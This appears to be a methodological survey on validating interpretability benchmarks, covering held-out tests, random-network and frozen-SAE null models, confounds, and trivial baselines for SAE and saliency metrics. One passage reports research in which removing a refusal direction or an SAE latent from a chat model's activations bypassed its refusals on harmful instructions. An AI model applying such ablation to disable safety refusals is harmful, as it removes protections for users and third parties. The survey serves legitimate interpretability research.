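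So far, there have probably been too few submissions for methods to overfit much to MIB's private test sets. Arad and colleagues received ten methods from four teams in the 2025 competition, and only one team entered the track for locating variables. The leaderboard was still accepting submissions when they published the results that November.

A more immediate problem is missing results. MIB's circuit track has 11 combinations of task and model, but Philipp Mondorf and colleagues, who generally had the best CPR, submitted their ensembles for only three, all on the two smallest models. Arad and colleagues note that limited memory or computing time may explain such gaps, but their effect is that Mondorf and colleagues' lead hasn't been tested on the larger models. An average over whichever combinations a team entered would hide this, so a leaderboard should compare methods only on the combinations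 they share.

The organisers of a leaderboard can slow overfitting to its private test set by limiting the number of submissions, publishing how many each team has made, and treating differences within the margin of error as ties. If a template generates the prompts, they can easily replace the private set by choosing new names and objects. They can also keep a final set and score submissions on it only once, at the end of a competition. In MIB's variable track, participants with a new type of method upload code along with their results, so the organisers need to make sure that the code can't copy the private prompts.

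### Latents and probes that did not transfer

Findings about SAE latents have often failed to hold when the input distribution changed. For eight of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original data and tested them on 300 altered examples per dataset. For instance, they translated text into other languages or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on SAE latents often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

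A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French one at all. It responds to the English phrase rather than the concept, and testing it on more English passages would only have confirmed the original description.

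They also tested whether the drop came from the SAE probes relying on irrelevant latents. They asked a language model to rank each probe's eight latents by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the original drop, so the main problem in these cases was that even the relevant latents did not generalise.

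Heindrich and colleagues found a different cause. They searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents for ones that signal whether a question is answerable, using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. The best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a probe on the raw activations. Luck can't explain the 80%, because by the formula above, the best meaningless latent would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the label, or an accuracy of about 55% if the latent is either on or off.

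Transfer was still uneven. The top latents did well on equations, where the question is unanswerable if a variable has no value, and a few matched the ordinary probe on another set of passages, but they did badly on yes/no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere.

The SAE did contain good latents for some of the datasets on which the SQuAD latents failed, but the search on SQuAD had missed them. A failed transfer can therefore mean that the search data were too narrow, rather than that the SAE has no suitable latent. A benchmark can separate these explanations by repeating the search on the new data and scoring the result on a further held-out set. If the new search succeeds, the SAE has a suitable latent that the original search missed.

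### What the refusal example tested

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a similar failure with refusal, in which a latent found in chat data did not generalise to web text. In the original experiment, reported in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using a large collection of mostly web text and the other using conversations with chatbots. They compared how well the two SAEs represented refusal, but did not test a latent from the chat SAE on web text.

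They compared the SAEs with a refusal direction computed without using either one. The direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, from 64 pairs. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated this direction about as well as 32 latents from the web SAE. The closest web latent often fired on words such as "bomb", while the best chat latent fired at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse.

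They also held out a type of evidence, testing the latents in a different way from how they chose them. From each SAE, they chose the latent whose direction was most similar to the refusal direction. They then removed that latent's direction from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction bypassed refusals more often than removing the web latent's, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself. This is much better evidence than similarity alone, though they did not check thoroughly whether removing these directions damaged the model in other ways.

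On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in activations and the web SAE explained 75%. A benchmark that reported only such standard quality measures would have made the two SAEs look fairly similar, even though one of them had no clean refusal latent.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and data, so differences between seeds could have contributed. But the pattern held when they trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen. The base-model SAE trained on chat data represented refusal better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text. This makes it less likely that one lucky training run explains the result, although all four SAEs had the same design and came from one small family of models.

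If refusals are rare in an SAE's training data, the SAE may not learn a latent for them, in which case searching its latents won't find a good one. A benchmark builder should therefore state what the SAE was trained on and include at least one test on text of a different kind from the training data.

### What fresh data can't rule out

A held-out test shows that a pattern recurs in new data, but a confound can recur there too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a model that translates into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. Suppose that in all the available data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to the person being male. More sentences from the same source would fit both explanations, however many were added, but a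 sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor would distinguish them.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A random split would put this quirk in both the training and test sets, so the latent would still score well. Comparing it with an ordinary probe wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the probe had also learned to respond to punctuation. The right held-out set would contain human texts that end in a full stop and ChatGPT texts that don't.

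A held-out set can also repeat errors in the original labels. On a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent that seemed to detect bad grammar had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent mistakes were ungrammatical sentences mislabeled as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences by majority vote, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. A held-out set with the original labels would have counted the latent's correct answers on those sentences as errors.

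## Comparing against random networks and random features

A network that has learned nothing can also produce good scores, and those scores can recur on fresh data. To check for this, a benchmark builder needs a null model, a version of the network, the SAE or the labels that lacks the structure the method claims to find but is otherwise as similar as possible. The builder must then rerun every step, from training the SAE to writing the descriptions, because any of them can raise the score on its own. If the score hardly falls, something other than that structure was producing it.

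### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Reporting the best of 16,000 meaningless latents is the same mistake.

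Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which probes, SAEs and circuit methods gave plausible explanations of random networks. In a small experiment of their own, they gave Google's language model BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. In cross-validation, a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences left out of its training.

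The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so correcting for multiple tests was enough to expose the error. The random BERT does receive the reviews, and its layers scramble "awful" and "wonderful" consistently, so the probe can probably still detect which words are present. Such a probe passes a held-out test, and only a comparison with the trained network shows that training had little to do with its success.

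Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a significance test for probes, which removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of the reported effects. In the simplest version of such a test, a researcher runs the pipeline on B random networks and counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 0.05. With only three random networks, p can't fall below 0.25, however large the gap.

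### Explanations as estimates

Beating a random network is, by Méloux and colleagues' own account, a very low bar. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and named rivals. An explanation e should answer a range of questions q about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain head were ablated. Its error is

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

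where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher has to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and D. If two incompatible explanations then share the lowest error, the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind can decide between them.

Méloux and colleagues describe their framework as tentative, and researchers must still make the hardest choice, which questions to ask. But the framework does clarify that a random network represents the hypothesis that the trained network learned nothing relevant. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish any particular account of what the network learned. For example, both accounts of the network that adds three numbers do far better on the trained network than on a random one, although at most one of them is true.

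### Randomisation tests for saliency maps

The best-known early tests of this kind come from image classification, where a saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or cumulatively across layers until the whole network was random, and checked whether the maps changed. They should change. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a map based on gradients is the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same maps for random networks as for trained ones. A companion test retrained the classifier on shuffled labels.

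Later work showed that the tests can fail good methods and pass bad ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), compared them with a test that blurs the regions a map marks as important and measures how far the classifier's confidence drops. Guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat several gradient methods on the blurring test. They give three reasons for the conflict:

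- Noise passes. The usual measure of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0, so they count as almost completely different, which is the best possible result.
- Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the randomised network ignores it too, and an accurate map should stay blank there.
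- Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its outputs stayed correlated with the originals, so accurate maps should have stayed similar as well.

Whether a method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images.

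Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody should rank methods by how much their maps change. Tests on SAEs avoid part of the problem because they measure a drop in a score, not just any change. A description written at random would change from one network to the next, but it wouldn't score well even on the trained network. The other two reasons still apply, so benchmark builders should confirm that randomising a network changed what it does.

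### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of test on SAEs at scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the untrained starting weights, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of the model:

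- Trained: the ordinary model.
- Step 0: the model before any training.
- Re-randomised with embeddings: random numbers replace every weight, but each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had in the trained model.
- Re-randomised without embeddings: the same, except that the model keeps its learned embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) and the matching weights at the output.
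- Noise control: the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looks different every time it occurs.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing.

In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest model, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. An earlier experiment on one-layer transformers also found a clear gap. A developer who validated a scorer on a small model might therefore wrongly trust it on a large one.

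Standard measures of SAE reconstruction quality were also much closer between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the noise control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, probably because they kept the scale of the trained model's weights. Comparing against step 0 alone would therefore have mixed the effects of learning and larger weights.

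The result held on two of the models with ten times as much SAE training data, and on a third with dictionaries of different sizes. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with five random seeds only on the smallest model, and they tested only one family of models with one explainer. Their results are enough to show that a high average fuzzing score doesn't imply learned features, but the gap may differ in size in other models.

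### Token entropy

The randomised models did differ from the trained ones in how many kinds of token each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most and added up its activation on each token type. If p_i is the share of the total that falls on type i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

measured here in bits. A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight words has an entropy of 3.

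In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it stayed low. One latent from a randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", names that share only those letters. The explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with possessions or authority. The difference between trained and randomised models wouldn't have been obvious from a few examples. A latent from the trained model that supposedly covered economic concepts also fired on just one word, "Development", in all three of its top passages.

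Entropy can't replace the fuzzing score, because the noise control's latents had consistently high entropy but were meaningless. The two measures are informative together, though. In randomised models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions, and only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A benchmark could therefore report fuzzing scores separately for low-entropy and high-entropy latents, which takes almost no extra work once the activations are available.

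### When a high score is right about something trivial

One reply is that the fuzzing scores on random networks may be correct. If a latent fires only on "papers" and is described as "the word 'papers'", the description is true, and a fair scorer should accept it.

Heap and colleagues explain why a random network can have such latents. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in toy experiments the outputs of a small random network looked sparse even when its inputs were plain noise. So random layers may create some of the apparent structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave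 open which effect matters more in transformers.

So a high score on a random network doesn't undermine the claim that a latent fires on "papers", but it does mean that a similar score on a trained network is not evidence that the network learned this feature, because the same score can occur where nothing was learned. The trained network may still have learned it, since it also needs to represent individual words, and the latent may even affect the network's output. Showing that effect would require an intervention on the trained network.

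### Dictionaries with frozen parts

A random network tests whether the model learned anything, while randomising the SAE and keeping the model unchanged tests whether the SAE did. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using three partly random baselines.

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
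- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs. Interpretability is GPT-4o mini's accuracy on a detection test. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples. Chance is 0.5 on these two tests. Causal editing is measured with the RAVEL test, which includes edits such as changing a model's activations so that it places Paris in Japan.

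Each of these comparisons uses the best baseline for that metric. The next table separates them for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Full training | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
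| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches full training in every comparison. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per metric across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, with three training runs for each SAE. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for causal editing. With only three runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality, so it is fairer to say that the baselines come close to full training than that they match it. Close scores are still bad for the metrics, because a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive when random directions reach 0.69.

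Causal editing scores should be compared with about 0.5 rather than 0. The score averages the share of edits that change the target fact and the share that leave other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing would get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. One frozen-decoder baseline on Llama 3 8B confirms this, scoring 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and its probes were exactly at chance. Full training scored only 0.53 on that model and 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma, so the near-ties there show that no method worked well. On layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real match for full training, but the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than doing nothing.

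### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder did best on interpretability and causal editing, but it is the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point r can have the form d = 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. If training sets u to the direction of a real feature, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with the feature. The closest of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09.

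Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any starting direction. This shows that no latent can point straight at the feature, but one can still lean a long way towards it. Their better evidence comes from tightening the limit to a minimum similarity of 0.95, which caps the lean at 0.31. Scores then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 for probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 for causal editing.

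The interpretability result has a more basic weakness, because autointerp scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder trains freely, so latents can learn sensible firing patterns whatever their decoder directions are. The frozen encoder is the right null baseline for claims about how well latents can be described, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Full training therefore seems to improve firing patterns considerably, which the headline comparison of 0.87 and 0.90 does not show.

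Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, several SAE designs reconstructed activations well but missed most of the known features. This result supports the criticism without relying on frozen parts.

### Scores that do separate trained from random

Some metrics do fall when the structure is gone. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Their SAEs read the activations of image models, and people had already labelled the images with attributes such as a striped belly. They tested two metrics of their own alongside three existing ones:

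- MATCHScore finds up to three latents whose firing best matches each attribute and averages the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It dropped clearly in both null conditions.
- TAPAScore uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird before and after an image editor adds spots to its breast. It measures whether the matched latents switch on or off as they should. It fell almost to zero.
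- MS, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly changed.
- FMS, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, hardly changed on bird photographs but did drop on everyday scenes.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that are neighbours in the original activations remain neighbours in the SAE's, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

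Human labels probably help, but they can't fully explain the difference, because sparse probing also uses labels and separated the frozen baselines only weakly. Klotz and colleagues also had a baseline that was easier to beat, because their untrained SAE was entirely random, whereas each of the frozen ones had a trained part. Their dictionaries had at most 4,096 latents, compared with 73,728, so a good match was less likely to occur by chance. They found that even an untrained SAE scores higher as its dictionary grows, so they subtract its MATCHScore from that of a trained SAE with the same number of latents. Any benchmark that compares dictionaries of different sizes could do the same.

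Heap and colleagues cite an experiment on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that the difference comes from the input. In text, a rare concept often has its own rare word, so a random network gets a good approximation of the concept directly from the input. A knight fork has no token of its own, so a network has to compute it from the positions of several pieces. Concepts that no single token identifies are therefore better test items for a benchmark of learned features.

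A metric can separate trained networks from random ones and still score the random ones above the nominal chance level of 0.5. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in single dimensions of the activation vector, reports average scores of 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them. At its threshold of 0.75, none of 175 candidates passed in two of the random models, but 11 passed in the third. Measuring improvement from 0.5 would have attributed similarities already present in the input to training.

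### Choosing a null model

The right null depends on the claim, and most claims need more than one:

| Null model | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, same search | The activations and the number of latents searched | "This latent matches the concept better than luck would allow" |
| Network retrained on shuffled labels | The architecture and the inputs | "This explanation reflects what the network learned from the labels" |
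| Re-randomised weights with matched norms | The architecture, the inputs and the scale of the weights | "Training produced this feature" |
| Re-randomised weights, learned embeddings kept | The learned vectors for each token | "The later layers compute this, and don't just pass it on" |
| Frozen or random SAE parts | The trained network | "Training the SAE found this" |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | The trained weights | "The scorer gives chance scores when tokens have no consistent identity" |

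Shuffling the labels would have flagged the salmon result but not the random BERT result, because the random BERT's activations carry real information about the reviews. Re-randomising the weights does flag the BERT result, provided that the new weights' norms match those of the trained model. For an SAE, the control should freeze the encoder if the claim is about when a latent fires, and the decoder if the claim is about the latent's direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the decoder's directions among the latents, which keeps every firing pattern and every direction but changes how they are paired. Metrics computed on activation traces need nulls that also preserve how smoothly each trace varies.

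A random baseline can also show which parts of a pipeline are needed for a result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the changes that finetuning makes to a model. The changes stood out from run-to-run noise by 15.9 standard deviations with the trained SAE and by 16.4 with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. Finetuning did change the activations, but judging by the one random dictionary tested, detecting the change did not require a trained SAE.

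Compute limits how many null runs a team can do. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the 19 null runs needed for p = 0.05 would take about 228 GPU-hours. Repeating a few runs and reporting the spread is a reasonable compromise, as long as someone checks that the null models trained properly. With only the Llama baseline that explained no variance, full training would have appeared to raise probing accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80, but the soft-frozen decoder baseline reached 0.77.

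## When a score follows a simpler property of the activations

A score that beats every null model may still mostly follow a simple property of the activations, such as their size, firing rate or smoothness over time. The same property can influence people's judgements, so agreement with human ratings doesn't rule this out.

### A worked example with firing rate

Suppose a new score correlates 0.60 with people's ratings of how interpretable 1,000 latents are, and its developers present this as validation. But the log firing rate (the logarithm of the share of tokens on which a latent fires) correlates 0.75 with the score and 0.78 with the ratings. Latents that fire often may have clearer examples, which would raise both the ratings and the score.

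The partial correlation measures how closely the score S and the rating R still go together once the firing rate F has been taken into account:

r_SR·F = (r_SR − r_SF × r_RF) / √((1 − r_SF²)(1 − r_RF²))

This is the same as fitting one straight line to predict S from F and another to predict R from F, then correlating the errors of the two predictions. Here it gives (0.60 − 0.585) / √(0.4375 × 0.3916) = 0.015 / 0.414, or about 0.04. With 1,000 latents the standard error is about 0.03, so the result is consistent with zero. The firing rate also predicts the ratings better than the score does, so the developers could have used it instead of the score.

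### Activation size in CLIP

One real example comes from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several CLIP models and measured each latent's clarity, the visual similarity of the images on which it fires most strongly. Across 17,455 latents in one model, clarity correlated 0.75 with the size of the activation on the top 20 images. Clarity also correlated positively, though more weakly, with firing rate and with average activation over all images, at least on a logarithmic scale. The positive correlation with firing rate is some evidence against the common assumption that latents become more interpretable as they fire more rarely.

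Rescaling a latent can test whether a score depends directly on the size of the latent's activations. Multiplying all of the activations by 10 and dividing the latent's decoder direction by 10 changes neither the SAE's reconstructions nor where the latent fires. A score based on the raw difference between the latent's activations on two texts would become ten times as large, so it would fail this test.

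Clarity would pass the rescaling test, because rescaling leaves the same 20 images at the top. The correlation of 0.75 must therefore have another cause. CLIP may represent coherent visual concepts more strongly, in which case clarity is measuring something real. Or the top images of a weak latent may barely differ in activation from hundreds of others, which would make the choice of 20 nearly arbitrary. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

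### Judges that rely on one cue

A language model judge can also rely on a much simpler cue than its score suggests. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In their intruder test, a judge sees five stretches of protein with some amino acids marked and has to find the one on which a latent does not fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

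Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A rule that compared only which amino acids were marked did slightly better, at 36.3%. Claude was right at least half the time on 17 latents, and so was the rule on 16 of those. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common marked amino acid happened to match that of the genuine stretches. Claude was right on 15.3% of those trials, compared with 34.6% of the other trials with the same latents.

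An amino acid is roughly the protein counterpart of a token, so these latents resemble the single-token latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Even if "fires on cysteine" is true, a high score on this test is poor evidence that the judge recognises anything beyond the amino acid, such as a zinc-binding site. The prompt told Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids, which probably made the problem worse.

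Agreement between a person and a language model can't rule out that both rely on the same cue. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose gave a person and a language model a similar test on a language model's latents. Their scores on 56 latents agreed strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but both could have picked the intruder by looking for the passage that lacked a word repeated in the others. Using intruders that contain the repeated word would show whether they did.

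The layout of a test can also reveal the answer. In the protein test, the genuine stretches are centred on the latent's strongest activation. If the marks on the intruder are placed at random, a rule that uses only the positions of the marks identifies the intruder 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook avoided this by copying real patterns of marks onto the intruder, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20.4%.

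### What a trivial predictor scores

The easiest remedy is to report how well the simple property does by itself. SAEBench's autointerp score shows why this matters. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes it, the score is a judge's plain accuracy on 14 passages. Ten are random, and the other four are passages on which the latent is known to fire. Suppose the latent also fires in a share p of the random passages, and those count as positive. A judge that always answers "no" then scores 10(1 − p)/14, and one that always answers "yes" scores (4 + 10p)/14:

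| Share of random passages with firing | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A description that conveys only "this latent is rare" could therefore score 0.71, and one that conveys only "this latent fires almost everywhere" could score 0.93. A partial correlation might miss this pattern, because it removes only linear relationships and the best constant answer scores well for both rare and very common latents. Using equal numbers of positive and negative passages for every latent would make every constant answer score 0.5.

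A missing baseline also makes *CE-Bench* hard to interpret. To score SAEs without a language-model judge, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) compared latents' activations on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Over 48 SAEs, their basic score had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's interpretability score. Subtracting a term for the SAE's sparsity raised this to 0.71. They didn't test sparsity alone in their comparison of formulas, so we can't tell how much the stories contribute to the agreement. They also chose the weight of the sparsity term to maximise agreement with SAEBench, so 0.71 is probably a little too high for new SAEs.

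### Large activations and explained variance

Even standard measures of how well an SAE rebuilds activations can depend heavily on a few large ones. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out in an online post that people use two definitions of the fraction of variance unexplained. If x_n is the activation vector on token n, x̂_n the SAE's version and x̄ the mean, then

pooled = Σ ‖x_n − x̂_n‖² / Σ ‖x_n − x̄‖²

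per token = (1/N) Σ (‖x_n − x̂_n‖² / ‖x_n − x̄‖²)

The pooled version is the usual statistical definition. SAEBench used the per-token version when he wrote.

Take 100 tokens and measure their vectors from the mean. One has a squared norm of 10,000, and the other 99 have a squared norm of 100 each. An SAE that gets the large one wrong by 1% and the others by 50% has a total squared error of 100 + 99 × 50 = 5,050. Dividing by the total of 19,900 gives a pooled error of about 25%, while the average error per token is about 50%. The table compares it with an SAE that has the opposite strengths:

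| | Error on the large token | Error on each other token | Pooled | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 1% | 50% | 25.4% | 49.5% |
| SAE B | 50% | 1% | 25.6% | 1.5% |

The pooled figure makes the two SAEs look equally good, although B is far better on 99 of the 100 tokens. The per-token figure hides B's failure on the large activation, which may strongly affect the model's output. The per-token figure can also become huge if a token's vector lies very close to the mean, because the denominator is almost zero. A benchmark can avoid choosing between the two figures by reporting the error separately for small, medium and large activations.

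In Heimersheim's data, the two definitions were roughly proportional across SAEs, though the ratio differed between the two layers he examined. Rankings within a layer should therefore hardly change, as long as everyone uses the same definition. Heimersheim at first mixed the definitions when he compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster. As a result, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which SAEs matched only with more than 100 latents active at once.

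With one definition throughout, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. He describes this as a weekend experiment on a small model, but clustering is still a useful trivial baseline. Explaining 80% of the variance is much less impressive if assigning each activation to one cluster does nearly as well.

### The value that replaces deleted pixels

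Tests of saliency maps have a similar problem with pixel values. A common test called Deletion replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with a baseline value, a few at a time, and measures how quickly the classifier's output falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) applied this test to more than 15 saliency methods. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the choice of baseline, such as zero, an average colour or random noise.

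This happens even in linear models. Suppose a classifier computes 3x₁ + x₂ from two pixels with values 1 and 5. Setting the first to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second appears more important. But adding the same amount of noise to either pixel changes the output three times as much for the first. Methods that multiply each weight by the pixel's value therefore score best with the zero baseline, while methods that use the weights alone score best with noise. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models in general. With the zero baseline, a pixel that is already zero can never appear important, even if the classifier depends on its being dark.

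A related test, Insertion, starts from an image made entirely of the baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings of methods were much more stable across 11 baselines, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike those the classifier was trained on. A method can score well there by quickly making the image look normal, so the stable ranking may reflect how the classifier handles such images.

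Replacing pixels with realistic content doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator may fill a deleted patch of snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead searched for a baseline image that brings the inputs to the classifier's last layer close to zero. It removed information with less distortion than the standard baselines, but it has to be computed separately for each classifier. A benchmark that uses a single baseline should at least report whether another baseline changes which method ranks first.

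### Matching and stratifying

It is best to make two perturbations the same size before comparing the responses to them. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, did this with models that read EEG, electrical recordings of brain activity. To test whether latents respond to alpha waves (8–12 Hz), they filtered these waves out and measured how much the latents' firing rates changed. For comparison, they filtered out an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz.

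Removing alpha waves changed firing rates 7.33 times as much as the other edit did, averaged over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer. But alpha waves are much stronger, so removing them changed the recordings three to eight times as much. Cao and colleagues then weakened the larger edit in each recording until both edits changed the signal by the same amount. The ratio fell to 1.42, and only 19 of the 27 combinations stayed above 1.

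They also left the edits unequal and divided each response by the size of its edit. This gave a ratio of 1.32 when they measured size as distance from the original signal, and 0.28 when they measured it as energy removed. Division works only if the response grows in proportion to the chosen measure. Matching doesn't need this assumption, but the experimenter still has to choose what to match, and here the matched edits removed different amounts of energy. With only one comparison band, the experiment also can't show that the latents respond specially to alpha waves.

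For the same reason, SAEs should be compared at equal sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan, generally rise with the number of latents active at once. An SAE design could therefore appear better at editing facts only because it keeps more latents active.

Stratifying means splitting latents into groups that share the simple property and checking whether the relationship holds within each group. Jedryszek and Crook asked whether latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained from another seed are better at detecting known biological concepts. The correlation was 0.51 across 735 latents, but only 0.09 to 0.19 within each type of concept. Latents for single amino acids tended to reappear and detected their concepts well, while those for biological functions did poorly on both measures, and this contrast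 accounted for much of the overall correlation. Some of the drop may instead be because correlations tend to shrink when a group covers a narrower range of values.

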